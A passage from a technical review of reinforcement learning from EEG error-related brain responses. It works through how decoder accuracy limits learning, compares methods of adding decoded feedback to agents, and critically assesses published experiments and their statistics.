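With a perfect decoder, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the penalty for a wrong action is one point larger than for a right one. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, the average penalty is 0.8 for a wrong action and 0.2 for a right one. The difference falls to 0.6, and every action, right or wrong, carries an extra average penalty of 0.2. This extra penalty does not change which action has the lowest average penalty, but it can do harm when the agent controls how long an attempt lasts.

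The contrast, $p - q$, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Ren and colleagues' decoder had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 78% when tested on new people, which would give a contrast of 0.35. As long as $p$ is larger than $q$, right actions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. This helps explain Poole and Lee's observation that agents have often learned from rather poor decoders. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the labels carry no information, and if $q$ is larger, the agent learns to do the opposite of what the trainer wants.

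A smaller contrast means that the agent needs more labels. Suppose it compares one right move with one wrong move, and wants the difference in their average penalties to be at least twice the standard error. The number of labels it needs for each move is

$$n = \frac{4\,[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,]}{(p-q)^2}$$

If the decoder is right 80% of the time for both good and bad moves, four labels per move are enough for the agent to tell which kind it is. At 60% the agent needs 48 labels per move, and at 55% it needs about 200. In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 labels and decoders that were between 55% and 75% accurate, depending on the trainer. With the worst of those decoders, 1,000 labels would be enough to judge only about five moves, so the agent can't learn about each move separately and has to generalise from one situation to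 similar ones.

### When repetition helps

Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose the trainer watches the same move five times, the decoder is right with probability 0.8 each time, and the agent goes with the majority. The majority is right if at least three of the five labels are:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.942$$

Combining five labels raises the accuracy from 80% to about 94%, but with a decoder that is right 60% of the time, it gives only 68%.

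The calculation fails if the decoder always errs on the same kind of action. A decoder that always judges four-fifths of moves correctly and always misjudges the rest, perhaps because the trainer never notices when the arm passes too close to the bottle, is still 80% accurate overall. But all five labels for any move will agree, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. A mixed case is more likely in practice. If the decoder is always wrong about 10% of moves and is right about 89% of the time on the others, five votes raise its accuracy from 80% to 89%. More votes can't raise it above 90%, and they make the agent more certain about the moves it has wrong.

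*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that decoders do have such blind spots. It used recordings from 12 people who watched an agent move through a maze. The decoder detected 77% of the agent's moves to a wrong cell and 72% of its mistakes in staying where it was. An agent that loses a point for each detected mistake would therefore lose slightly less on average for staying still than for moving to a wrong cell. The gap is small, but accuracy also varied a lot between individual mistakes. Even after averaging over everyone, the standard deviation was 13 percentage points for wrong moves and 7 for right ones. Certain mistakes seem to be hard to detect in most people's EEG, so recruiting more trainers would not fully solve the problem.

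Many algorithms store past moves and train on each one repeatedly. This makes good use of scarce labels, but it doesn't correct wrong ones. Using a label five times repeats any error in it, so it isn't equivalent to collecting five independent labels.

### Adding the signal to the task's own reward

Many tasks come with at least a simple reward, such as a point for grasping the cup. The programmer can then keep that reward, $r$, and add the decoded judgement to it:

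$$r' = r + \alpha h$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the judgement counts. In the simplest version that Xu and colleagues tried, the agent receives a penalty whenever the decoder detects an error. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) instead sets $h$ to one minus the decoder's error probability and combines it with the task's signals for success and collisions. For example, an error probability of 0.8 gives $h = 0.2$.

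The weight is hard to choose because the judgements arrive at every step, while the task reward may arrive only once. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 for grasping the cup after 50 correct moves, and a penalty of $\alpha$ for every flag. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, about ten of these moves will be wrongly flagged. Even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalties add up to 1, which cancels the reward for success. A much smaller weight would avoid this, but the agent would then learn little from the trainer.

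One solution is to change the weight during training. Xu and colleagues reduce it exponentially, using

$$\alpha(e) = 3e^{-e/80}$$

where the $e$ in the exponent and in $\alpha(e)$ is the number of attempts so far and the other is the mathematical constant. The weight starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 attempts and to 0.25 after 200. The trainer's judgements thus dominate while the agent has little else to go on, and decoding errors matter less and less once it has begun to earn the real reward.

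*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a thesis on the same robot task as Kim, Shin and Lee's paper, proposes the reverse, starting with a low weight so that the agent explores freely and raising it later to emphasise the trainer's preferences. The thesis did not test such a schedule. It compared fixed weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and reported the highest returns at 0.7.

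Whether to fade out the feedback or keep its weight high depends on what the task reward leaves out. If the trainer wants only a successful grasp, the feedback is a temporary aid and should fade. If the trainer also wants the arm to keep well clear of the bottle, and the task reward does not cover this, fading out the feedback removes the agent's only incentive to keep its distance. But keeping the weight high makes the decoder's errors a permanent part of the goal.

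Certain kinds of added reward provably leave the best policy unchanged. However, the guarantee described in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) covers fixed signals of a particular mathematical form, and raw brain feedback generally does not have that form.

### Changing values, choices and memories

An added reward reaches the Q-value gradually, through many small updates. The programmer can also change the Q-value directly:

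$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha h(s,a)$$

This takes effect faster, but $\alpha$ now has to suit the size of the Q-values. In the earlier example, the direct route to the cup was worth 0.81 and the detour 0.656, a difference of 0.154. If $\alpha = 0.1$, one false flag on the direct route lowers its value to 0.71, and the agent still prefers it. If $\alpha = 0.2$, the value drops to 0.61 and the agent takes the detour.

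A gentler version, which Poole and Lee call action biasing, leaves the stored Q-values alone and adds the judgement only at the moment of choosing:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + \alpha h(s,a)\,]$$

Another version, control sharing, makes the agent follow the trainer's apparent preference with probability $\alpha$ and its own policy the rest of the time. In both versions, a decoding error can make the agent try a bad move, but the agent can discover that the move was bad because it records the task reward it received. Both versions also need a model that predicts how the trainer would judge possible moves, because the agent has to compare moves it has not made yet and cannot do so from the latest label alone.

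The brain signal can also influence which stored experiences the agent practises. In prioritised replay, the agent practises higher-priority experiences more often, and the priority is usually the size of the temporal-difference error. An experience with a priority of 3 typically comes up three times as often as one with a priority of 1. The signal can raise or lower these priorities without changing the reward stored with each experience, so a false label mainly wastes practice time. It can still distort learning if outcomes depend partly on luck and the signal makes the agent practise lucky outcomes too often.

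Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, use one formula for rewards, Q-values and priorities:

$$n_t = (x_t + c_t\,\mu_X[\hat{y}_t])\,\beta$$

Here $x_t$ is the number to change, $\hat{y}_t$ is the decoder's label for the action, such as "optimal" or "not optimal", and $c_t$ is the decoder's confidence in that label. $\mu_X[\hat{y}_t]$ is the typical value of that number for actions with the same label. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 0.5, and the typical values are +0.3 for optimal actions and −0.3 for the others. With 70% confidence and $\beta = 1$, the Q-value becomes 0.71 if the label is "optimal" and 0.29 if it is "not optimal". Unlike the weight $\alpha$ in the other rules, the scale factor $\beta$ multiplies the original number as well as the adjustment.

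### Predicting the trainer's reaction

A trainer can watch a few hundred moves, but a reinforcement-learning agent may need many thousands. The usual solution is to train a second model, $\hat{h}(s,a)$, on the labels collected so far. The model can be a small neural network that learns to minimise its prediction error,

$$\sum_t \left(h_t - \hat{h}(s_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

and its predictions can then replace $h$ in any of the rules above. TAMER, originally built for button presses, goes further and has the agent simply choose the action with the highest predicted approval.

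Such a model also reduces noise, because it tends towards the average label across situations it groups as similar. But if the decoder makes a systematic error in some situations, the model can just as easily spread that error to others that look similar.

For slow signals such as fNIRS, Poole and Lee describe one approach that spreads each reaction over several recent moves, weighting each move by the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. Santaniello and colleagues instead use four-second windows of signal and leave a proper treatment of the delay to future work.

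Akinola and colleagues use their model in a way that keeps brain feedback out of the reward altogether. Their simulated robot has to cross a room to a fixed goal without hitting obstacles, and earns its reward only on arrival. Training has three stages:

1. The trainer watches the robot make about 600 random moves, one every 1.5 seconds. A route-planning program works out the best move at each point, and the researchers use its answers to calibrate the decoder.
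2. The trainer watches the robot attempt the task. A network with a single hidden layer of 16 units learns from up to 1,000 decoded labels to predict which moves the trainer will approve of, and the robot follows these predictions. At one move every 1.5 seconds, 1,000 labels take about 25 minutes.
3. The trainer leaves, and the robot learns from the task reward. At the start of each attempt it decides at random whether to follow the predictions from the second stage or its own policy. The probability of following the predictions falls steadily to zero.

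The predictions only have to lead the robot to the goal occasionally, so that it earns some reward to learn from. Once the robot stops using them, a poor decoder no longer limits how good the final policy can be. However, the method needs a task reward that captures what the trainer wants. If the predictions reliably lead the robot away from the goal, it will also learn very little from its early attempts.

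Xu and colleagues collect all their labels before the agent starts and make a stronger assumption about the trainer. They suppose that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind, which chooses better actions more often:

$$\pi_h(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q_h(s,a)/\kappa)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q_h(s,a')/\kappa)}$$

The smaller $\kappa$ is, the more strongly this policy favours the best action. The software adjusts $Q_h$ to make actions the trainer seemed to accept likely under the policy and flagged actions unlikely. The algorithm as printed maximises a sum of probabilities, so one wrong label can change the score by at most 1. The more common score, based on logarithms, would have no such limit, and a few confident mistakes could dominate it.

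To turn $Q_h$ into a reward, they work out which reward would make those Q-values correct:

$$r_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_h(s',a')$$

With few labels, $Q_h$ can jump erratically from one state to the next. The method therefore adds a correction to $Q_h$, chosen to keep the resulting rewards small, including on random moves that nobody labelled. Because the correction depends only on the state, it can't change which action looks best in a given state.

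The weakness of this approach is that approving of an action is different from choosing it. If two routes to the goal are equally good, a trainer may approve of both every time. But the probabilities in $\pi_h$ have to add up to 1, so the model can't give both routes a probability near 1, and training it to raise one route's probability will lower the other's.

### Choosing what to show the trainer

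Labels are more useful when they concern moves the agent is unsure about. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, let a simulated robot run at full speed through moves it already understands and slow down only when it needs an opinion. Their network gives each action two numbers, the evidence that it is good, $e_g$, and the evidence that it is bad, $e_b$. From these the software calculates the probability that the action is good and its confidence in that estimate:

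$$\hat{p} = \frac{e_g + 1}{e_g + e_b + 2}, \qquad c = \frac{e_g + e_b}{e_g + e_b + 2}$$

With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the confidence is 0. With 6 units of evidence for and 2 against, the probability is 0.7 and the confidence is 0.8. If the confidence is below a set threshold, the robot slows down and the decoder supplies a label. Otherwise the robot continues without a label.

This measure of confidence depends on the total amount of evidence, even when the evidence conflicts. With 9 units on each side, the confidence is 0.9, so the robot may stop asking for feedback even though the evidence doesn't show whether the action is good. Noisy labels could easily produce such a split. The training procedure includes a penalty that pulls both amounts towards zero, which may make this less common.

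Choosing which moves to ask about also affects the decoder. If the robot asks only about doubtful moves, a larger share of them will be wrong than in ordinary play. A move the decoder flags as wrong is then more likely to be wrong, but errors may stand out less in the EEG, and the decoder's probabilities will need correcting for the higher error rate.

Xu and colleagues argue that an EEG experiment needs coherent material, so they show the trainer 10 or 20 complete games. A search program picks each move in these games by maximising

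$$Q(s,a) + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the program has tried that action there, and $k$ is 0.5. After 20 visits, an action tried twice gets a bonus of 0.61 and one tried ten times gets 0.27. The games therefore cover a variety of positions while still tending towards the goal. The disadvantage is that the program chooses them before training, so it can't respond to whatever the agent later finds confusing.

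### Weighting labels by confidence

A yes-or-no label discards the difference between a clear brain response and a doubtful one. Suppose a trainer watches the same move three times and the decoder gives error probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. By majority vote the move was right. But if the probabilities are accurate, the errors are independent, and right and wrong moves are equally common, the correct way to combine them is to multiply the odds:

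$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

Odds of four to one mean an 80% probability that the move was wrong. The one clear recording outweighs the other two, as it should, because each of those was close to 50/50.

A simple way to do something similar with a reward is to set $h = 1 - 2p_{\text{err}}$, where $p_{\text{err}}$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the move being an error. This gives −0.8 for a probability of 0.9, +0.2 for 0.4, and 0 for 0.5, where the decoder's output favors neither answer. The rule that Kim, Shin and Lee use, $1 - p_{\text{err}}$, ranks moves in the same order but gives the agent a reward of 0.5 in that uncertain case. Both rules depend on well-calibrated probabilities. If the decoder is overconfident, its worst errors get the largest weights.

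Wang and colleagues instead judge labels using the confidence of the model that predicts the trainer's reaction. They keep a second memory, the "purified buffer", for labels that match the model's high-confidence predictions, and train the model on samples from both memories. They reason that most labels are right and should agree with each other, so the wrong ones should stand out. This may work well for random errors, but if the decoder keeps making the same mistake, the model will learn to predict it and the wrong labels will enter the purified buffer. Their decoders were between 55% and 73% accurate, so at the lower end only slightly more than half the labels were right.

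### How the methods cope with a poor decoder

| Where the signal enters | What the method needs | What a poor decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reward | No task reward, but $p > q$ for every important kind of action | Slows learning; systematic errors become part of the goal |
| Added to the task reward | A task reward and a suitable weight | False alarms can outweigh success unless the weight is small or fades |
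| Added to the Q-value | A weight that suits the size of the Q-values | Reverses choices between actions of similar value |
| Choice of action | A task reward and a model of the trainer's reactions | Makes the agent try bad actions, whose true rewards it still records |
| Replay priority | A task reward and a store of labelled experience | Makes the agent practise less useful experiences |
| Early exploration only | A task reward and a model that sometimes leads to success | Wastes early attempts, with little effect on the final policy if learning gets going |

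The methods that best tolerate a poor decoder all rely on a task reward, so they are least suited to tasks whose goal nobody can write down, where brain feedback would be most valuable. Wang and colleagues do the most to limit the effect of wrong feedback. Their robot follows the trainer's apparent preferences for the first 20% of training and imitates a past move only if the return that followed was higher than its current estimate for that position. As the robot improves, fewer early moves meet this condition, so it can surpass the policy it started with.

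Researchers can measure how much noise a method tolerates by adding some on purpose. Santaniello et al. flip the decoder's output with probability $\tau$, which changes the contrast from $p - q$ to $(1 - 2\tau)(p - q)$. A contrast of 0.6 falls to 0.48 when $\tau = 0.1$ and to zero when $\tau = 0.5$. If an agent learns just as well at $\tau = 0.5$, its success can't have come from the brain signal. Akinola et al. and Wang et al. also test their methods on simulated trainers whose feedback is correct at a fixed rate. But random flips average out, so an agent that learns despite 30% random flips may still fail with a real decoder that is wrong just as often but always about the same moves.

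## Do agents learn better from people's error responses?

Agents that learn from people's error responses have usually done better than agents without this help, but most experiments used weak baselines, agents that either moved at random or earned a useful reward only on rare successes. Few studies have tested whether agents learn better from brain responses than from button presses. In some of the experiments with the most ambitious tasks, nobody watched the agent.

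### Who was watching?

In a live experiment, the trainer watches the agent while it learns, and each decoded response can change what the agent does next. In a recorded experiment, researchers collect the brain responses and feed them to the agent later. A simulated trainer is a program that has the right answer but gives the wrong one at a fixed rate, such as 30% of the time.

Live experiments are slow, but they test the whole system under real conditions, where the trainer may get bored, the electrodes may shift, and mistakes become rarer as the agent improves. Recordings keep the real noise of an EEG signal, but the recorded person can't react to anything new the agent does. If the recordings come from a different task, a program also has to choose one for each of the agent's moves, and it can only choose sensibly if it already has a measure of whether the move was good. Simulated trainers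 make it easy to run hundreds of tests, but their random mistakes average out more easily than a real decoder's.

### Learning from brain responses alone

The 2010 experiment showed that the idea could work, though not efficiently. A virtual robot had to find the right one of five positions. According to Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues, the robot lost 1 point when the decoder detected a large error, lost half a point for a small one, and gained 1 point otherwise. With one participant, it settled on the right position in 92% of runs, after about 70 moves. With the other, it did so in about 75% of runs, after about 100 moves. With perfect feedback, the robot could have found the right position by trying each one once.

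The half-point penalty was not widely adopted, and most later agents have received only a yes or no. In a later experiment, researchers told four people which positions of a robot arm counted as small and large errors, then had them watch the arm move. The decoder distinguished errors from correct moves 80% of the time, but it could not distinguish small errors from large ones.

*Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015) describes a much more thorough live test, which appears to be the one in Iturrate Gil's thesis. The 12 healthy volunteers watched a cursor on a row of nine squares, a simulated arm, and a real arm two metres away that pointed at positions on a transparent panel between it and them. Calibration took about 25 minutes per experiment. The device then started every run with no prior information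 about the task, and its only reward was the usual plus or minus one point from the decoder.

The decoder was right 73.8% of the time for the cursor, 72.5% for the simulated arm and 74.3% for the real one. In a run of 100 moves, the devices reached the target about 12.5 times on average, compared with about 2.3 times for a device moving at random. Results varied a lot between people and runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 targets. After some practice, the cursor needed about 1.2 times as many moves as the shortest route, and the arms needed about twice as many. Some of the extra moves were exploration, because the program still chose at random at least 20% of the time.

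Two further checks suggest that the decoder was picking up the volunteers' judgements and not their eye movements. The arms learned to reach two targets that had not appeared during calibration about as well as they reached the familiar ones. And when the researchers used the same features and type of classifier to distinguish the directions of the moves, the classifier did no better than chance.

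Random movement is a weak control, since an agent that learns anything useful will beat it. Iturrate and colleagues also used a stricter one, in which the same algorithm learned from random rewards. After only 10 moves of the cursor or 15 of the arms, the device had learned significantly more correct moves from real brain responses than from random rewards, so the brain responses carried useful information. But the researchers did not train a device on perfect judgements, so it is hard to tell how much the decoding errors impaired learning.

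The tasks were also very small. An arm with 13 positions and four directions has at most 52 moves to learn, so a run of 100 moves gives it about two labels for each. At 74% accuracy, it would need about seven labels per move to judge with reasonable confidence whether the move is right. The arm can manage with fewer because it needs only one good move from each position it visits, and it often has more than one to choose from. A robot with thousands of situations to learn would not have this advantage.

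An agent needs less feedback if it doesn't have to learn the routes. In another live experiment that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, the program worked out the best route to each of 25 squares in advance, so it needed the error responses only to identify which square the person had in mind. With four participants, the cursor found the target in 21 to 25 moves on average, compared with 150 when it moved at random. Schiatti and colleagues had a robot learn both the routes and the intended target on a grid of the same size, with eight people watching live. Their decoder was right only about 60% of the time, and the robot had identified the correct target at 60–80% of its steps.

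Kim and colleagues instead trained their robot to learn what a person's hand gestures mean. A sensor converted each gesture into four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how tightly the hand was closed. The robot then moved left, right or forward while the person watched, knowing which movement they had asked for. The decoder checked two overlapping 0.7-second stretches of EEG for error responses. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder found none, and 0 otherwise. Checking two stretches made the decoder less likely to mistake an error for approval, but it also produced more false alarms.

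Seven people worked live with a simulated robot and seven with a real one, and two people did both. The decoder's balanced accuracy averaged 91% in simulation and 90% with the real robot. That is much higher than in most experiments, perhaps because the participants had just given a command and knew what should happen next. But the real robot made only 34 mistakes in total, and the decoder missed six of them. For each of four participants, a sensitivity of 100% means that it caught four mistakes out of four.

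The simulated robot chose the right action in 89% of its 90 trials per person, and the real one in 92% of 60, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In simulation, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the trials than in the first. This suggests that it learned, but there was no comparison with a robot that received no brain feedback. The robots also had a head start, because the researchers had already shown the program another person's gestures, three times each, with perfect simulated feedback. Mistakes may also have become rarer partly because the algorithm tries out alternative actions less often as it gathers data. An extra test with one participant provides better evidence. The robot had no head start in that test, and its learning was still stable, with a balanced decoding accuracy of 85%.

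Roset and colleagues ran the only experiment that included a person with a spinal cord injury. Their program learned to recognise from brain activity whether the user wanted to open or close a hand, using error responses to correct itself. Over four sessions, its accuracy rose from chance towards that of the error decoder. With only one injured and one healthy participant, the experiment shows little more than that such a system can work.

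### Adding brain responses to a sparse reward

The other main experiments also gave the agent a task reward, and tested whether brain feedback helped it learn faster. Akinola and colleagues used the feedback only to guide early exploration. Their simulated robot started each attempt within the same 20-centimetre square in an 11-by-12-metre room. On each move it could drive forward 30 centimetres or turn 30 degrees to either side, and the shortest route to the goal took 17 to 19 moves. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting an obstacle, and lost 1 for any other move.

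Seven people each completed a 20-minute calibration session, then watched the robot live for 25 minutes. The robot then trained without them. It learned the task with feedback from the five trainers whose decoders were 60–67% accurate, while a robot given only the task reward struggled. The other two trainers' decoders were 56% and 57% accurate, and their feedback was too poor to help. Tests with simulated trainers also suggested that an accuracy of about 60% is enough. The published learning curves for real trainers cover only the five successes, so average results with new trainers will probably be lower than the curves show.

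These accuracies are hard to interpret. If a robot picks at random from three moves and only one is best, two-thirds of its moves are wrong, so a decoder that always reports an error will be right 67% of the time. Unless the researchers balanced the test data, an accuracy of 60–67% could be no better than that decoder's. The robot's success in learning a useful policy is stronger evidence that the labels carried information, because it could not have learned one if they had all been the same.

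The choice of baseline also matters. Akinola and colleagues wrote a second reward by adding two terms to the sparse one, for the distance to the goal and for facing the right way. Training with this reward also solved the task, so brain feedback wasn't necessary. Under the sparse reward, a robot that has never found the goal loses about 100 points by crashing at once and 120 by driving around safely until time runs out. Unless the learning algorithm discounted later penalties heavily, this favored crashing, which may partly explain why the sparse-reward baseline did so badly.

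Xu and colleagues report that brain feedback made an agent learn 2.25 times faster in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where its only other reward was for winning or losing. They tried two ways of using the feedback. In the simpler one, which they call "full access", the agent receives a label for every move it makes during training. In the other, which produced the 2.25-fold speed-up, the agent learns from a reward function based on five people's responses to 10 or 20 games prepared in advance. This second method also outperformed full access, and it used an average of 506 labels per run compared with 2,070.

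Participants never watched the learning agent in the second method, and they probably didn't in the first either. Each session lasted less than 15 minutes, with one move every 1.5 seconds. At that pace, 2,070 labels would take 52 minutes, and the researchers averaged their results over 10 training runs, so a person would have had to watch for more than eight hours to label them all. The full-access runs therefore probably reused recorded responses, although the paper does not say so.

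Brain feedback reduced the number of games the agent needed to learn, but the agent without it also learned to win every time. Extra games in a simulation take almost no effort, while each trainer has to sit through an EEG session. Reducing the number of attempts would matter more on a real robot, where every failed attempt takes time and may break something.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from people's brain signals. The search program that chose the moves in the prepared games already favoured moves that had led to the goal, and the agent without brain feedback had no access to these games. Even if the decoder had labelled most moves "correct" at random, the method would have taught the agent to favour the search program's moves, many of which were good. Training an agent on the same games with shuffled labels would show how much this matters, but the paper does not include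 that comparison. It does include a simpler way of learning from the same labels, tested on data from two participants. This helped less, especially with the less accurate decoder.

Xu and colleagues also wanted to avoid calibrating the decoder on the task the agent has to learn, since calibration requires someone to know the right moves already. A decoder trained on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling egg, had an AUC of 0.81 on the maze, and one trained on Wobble, in which a cursor moves towards a target, had 0.69. A decoder trained on the maze had 0.79 on Catch and 0.68 on Wobble. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier reported 0.91 for the transfer from Catch to the maze, but that is higher than the score of a decoder trained on the maze itself, so 0.81 is more plausible. Reusing a decoder seems to work between similar games, but with some loss of accuracy.

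### From grids to a robot arm

By 2025, live experiments had shown that error responses could teach small tasks and help an agent with a sparse reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, from Korea University, added a much harder task. A simulated arm with seven joints had to pick up an object and carry it past several obstacles to a marked area, moving continuously rather than from square to square. The researchers measured whether the arm succeeded, how direct its path was and how often it hit something.

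To do this, they replaced the live trainer with a public dataset of brain responses from 12 people who had watched a robot. This appears to be the dataset of Ehrlich and Cheng, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe. In that experiment, people pressed a key to indicate a direction, and a robot turned its head either that way or another way. They never saw the arm that their responses were meant to train.

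Each training run lasted 250,000 steps. At one judgement every 1.5 seconds, a live trainer would need about 104 hours to label them all, so the program must have reused the same recordings. The paper says that the recordings were "streamed sequentially" through the decoder, but not how the program matched them to the arm's actions. If it did not match them, the feedback was unrelated to those actions. If it used an error recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the program already had a way to identify mistakes, and the experiment tested the learning algorithm on programmed judgements with realistic EEG noise. That is a useful test, but it does not show that a person watching this arm would produce usable feedback.

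| Study | Trainer | Participants | Decoder | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues | Live | 12 | 72.5–74.3% accuracy | Move a cursor or an arm to a target | Random moves; random rewards | About 12.5 targets per 100 moves; 2.3 with random moves |
| Kim and colleagues | Live | 7 in simulation, 7 with a real robot | 91% and 90% balanced accuracy | Learn the meaning of three gestures | None without brain feedback | 89% and 92% of actions correct |
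| Akinola and colleagues | Live for 25 minutes, then absent; also simulated | 7 | 56–67% accuracy | Drive across a room with obstacles | Sparse reward; hand-written dense reward | Helped with 5 trainers out of 7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Recorded while people watched prepared games | 5 | AUC of 0.89, or 0.81 when trained on Catch | Solve a maze | Win-or-lose reward | 2.25 times faster |
| *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* | Recorded during a different task | 12 | No accuracy given | Carry an object past obstacles with a simulated arm | Sparse reward | Success rate of 0.37 at the best weight; 0.22 without feedback |

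### Is a success rate of 37% better than 22%?

The Korea University researchers tried five weights for the brain feedback:

| Weight of the feedback | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

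The paper does not define the ± figures or give the number of results behind each row. They are probably standard deviations, which measure how much individual results differ from the average. If every result lies between 0 and 1 and the average is $m$, the standard deviation can't be much larger than $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.41 for an average of 0.22 and 0.48 for an average of 0.37. The reported figures of 0.38 and 0.45 are close to these limits, so most individual results were near 0 or near 1. If each result is the success rate of one trained arm, most arms either learned the task well or hardly learned it at all. The higher average of 0.37 would mean that more arms learned it, not that a typical arm succeeds about a third of the time.

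Large, overlapping spreads do not prove that the feedback had no effect. They mean that it takes many runs to detect one. With $n$ independent training runs for each condition, the standard error of the difference between 0.22 and 0.37 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38^2 + 0.45^2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.59}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The true gain probably lies within about two standard errors of the measured gain of 0.15:

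| Training runs per condition | Standard error | Rough 95% range for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | −0.37 to +0.67 |
| 20 | 0.13 | −0.11 to +0.41 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.00 to +0.30 |
| 200 | 0.04 | +0.07 to +0.23 |

Five runs per condition are too few to tell whether the feedback helped a great deal or did harm. A gain of this size would begin to stand out from chance only with about 60 runs per condition, each using a separately trained arm. Testing the same arm hundreds of times measures that arm precisely but gives little information about how the next one will turn out.

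Choosing the best of five weights makes the gain look larger than it is. If all five weights had the same true success rate and each was tested in five runs, the best of the five averages would typically be about 0.2 above that rate by luck alone, which is more than the reported gain. With 60 runs per weight, it would be about 0.06 above.

The drop from 0.37 at a weight of 0.3 to 0.14 at 0.5 is larger, so about 22 runs per weight would detect it. The drop is also plausible, because a high weight amplifies the decoder's errors. But showing that a weight of 0.5 is worse than no feedback would take around 150 runs per condition. A weight of 0.7 worked best in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, so the best weight evidently depends on details such as how the program converts the decoder's probability into a reward.

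The paper's claim that small and moderate weights reduced collisions has even less support. At weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the arm hit things more often on average than it did without feedback. At 0.3 it averaged 0.13 fewer collisions, with a spread of about 9. The arm had the fewest collisions at 0.5, and the researchers argue that the strongest feedback made it cautious. That may be true, but the spread at that weight is 15.

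Their strongest evidence comes from a separate test, in which they fixed the weight at 0.3 and trained the arm five times with each of the 12 people's recordings. With nearly all of them, the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward alone. Across 60 runs with feedback, such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck if each comparison had its own baseline runs. But if all 12 shared the same few baseline runs, one set that happened to do badly would make the feedback look good in every comparison. The paper also does not say whether the returns in the learning curves include the extra reward from the brain feedback. If they do, the curves partly measure the feedback itself.

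Random feedback would be an especially useful control. The arm's extra reward at each step is $\alpha(0.5 - p)$, where $p$ is the decoder's error probability. If $p$ is usually below 0.5, the arm gets a small bonus for almost any action, which could change how it explores even if the decoder's output is unrelated to the arm's actions. Running the same recordings in shuffled order would separate this effect from guidance by the person's responses.

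### Are brain responses better than button presses?

None of the live experiments in the table trained a second agent on button presses. Xu and colleagues did compare the two kinds of labels, though not the agents that would learn from them. They asked anonymous online workers to watch an agent in a maze and press one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. The agent moved correctly 80% of the time, at one of three speeds. The researchers then excluded workers who had responded to fewer than half of the moves, which removed 25% at the slowest speed and 43% at the fastest. Set against the average accuracy of EEG decoders for 12 people who watched a maze in the laboratory, the results were as follows:

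| Source of the labels | Time between moves | Right moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 1.5 seconds | 70% | 73% |
| Key presses | 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% |
| Key presses | 1 second | 70% | 53% |
| Key presses | 0.5 seconds | 56% | 22% |

At the same speed, EEG was much better at catching wrong moves and slightly worse at recognising right ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that error responses are the better source of feedback. But the EEG participants sat in a laboratory with a researcher, while the online workers were unsupervised and some barely took part. A fair test would have the same people judge the same moves both ways.

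The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because an EEG decoder labels every move, while a worker may not press anything. The researchers probably counted a missing press as a failure. If so, 53% is the share of wrong moves that were labeled correctly, and the workers' actual presses could have been much more accurate. Missing labels do less harm than false ones because the agent can ignore unlabeled moves.

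EEG was also slower than key presses. At the slowest speed, workers pressed the key an average of 0.36 seconds after a correct move and 0.54 seconds after a wrong one, while the decoder needed 0.8 seconds of signal to classify the person's response. EEG's advantage is that the person does not have to press anything, which matters more as the agent speeds up. Workers rated their comfort at 5.4 out of 7 when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds and at 3.9 when it moved every half second. The researchers did not report comfort ratings from people wearing the electrode cap, and they did not test the decoder at the faster speeds, where the responses to successive moves would overlap.

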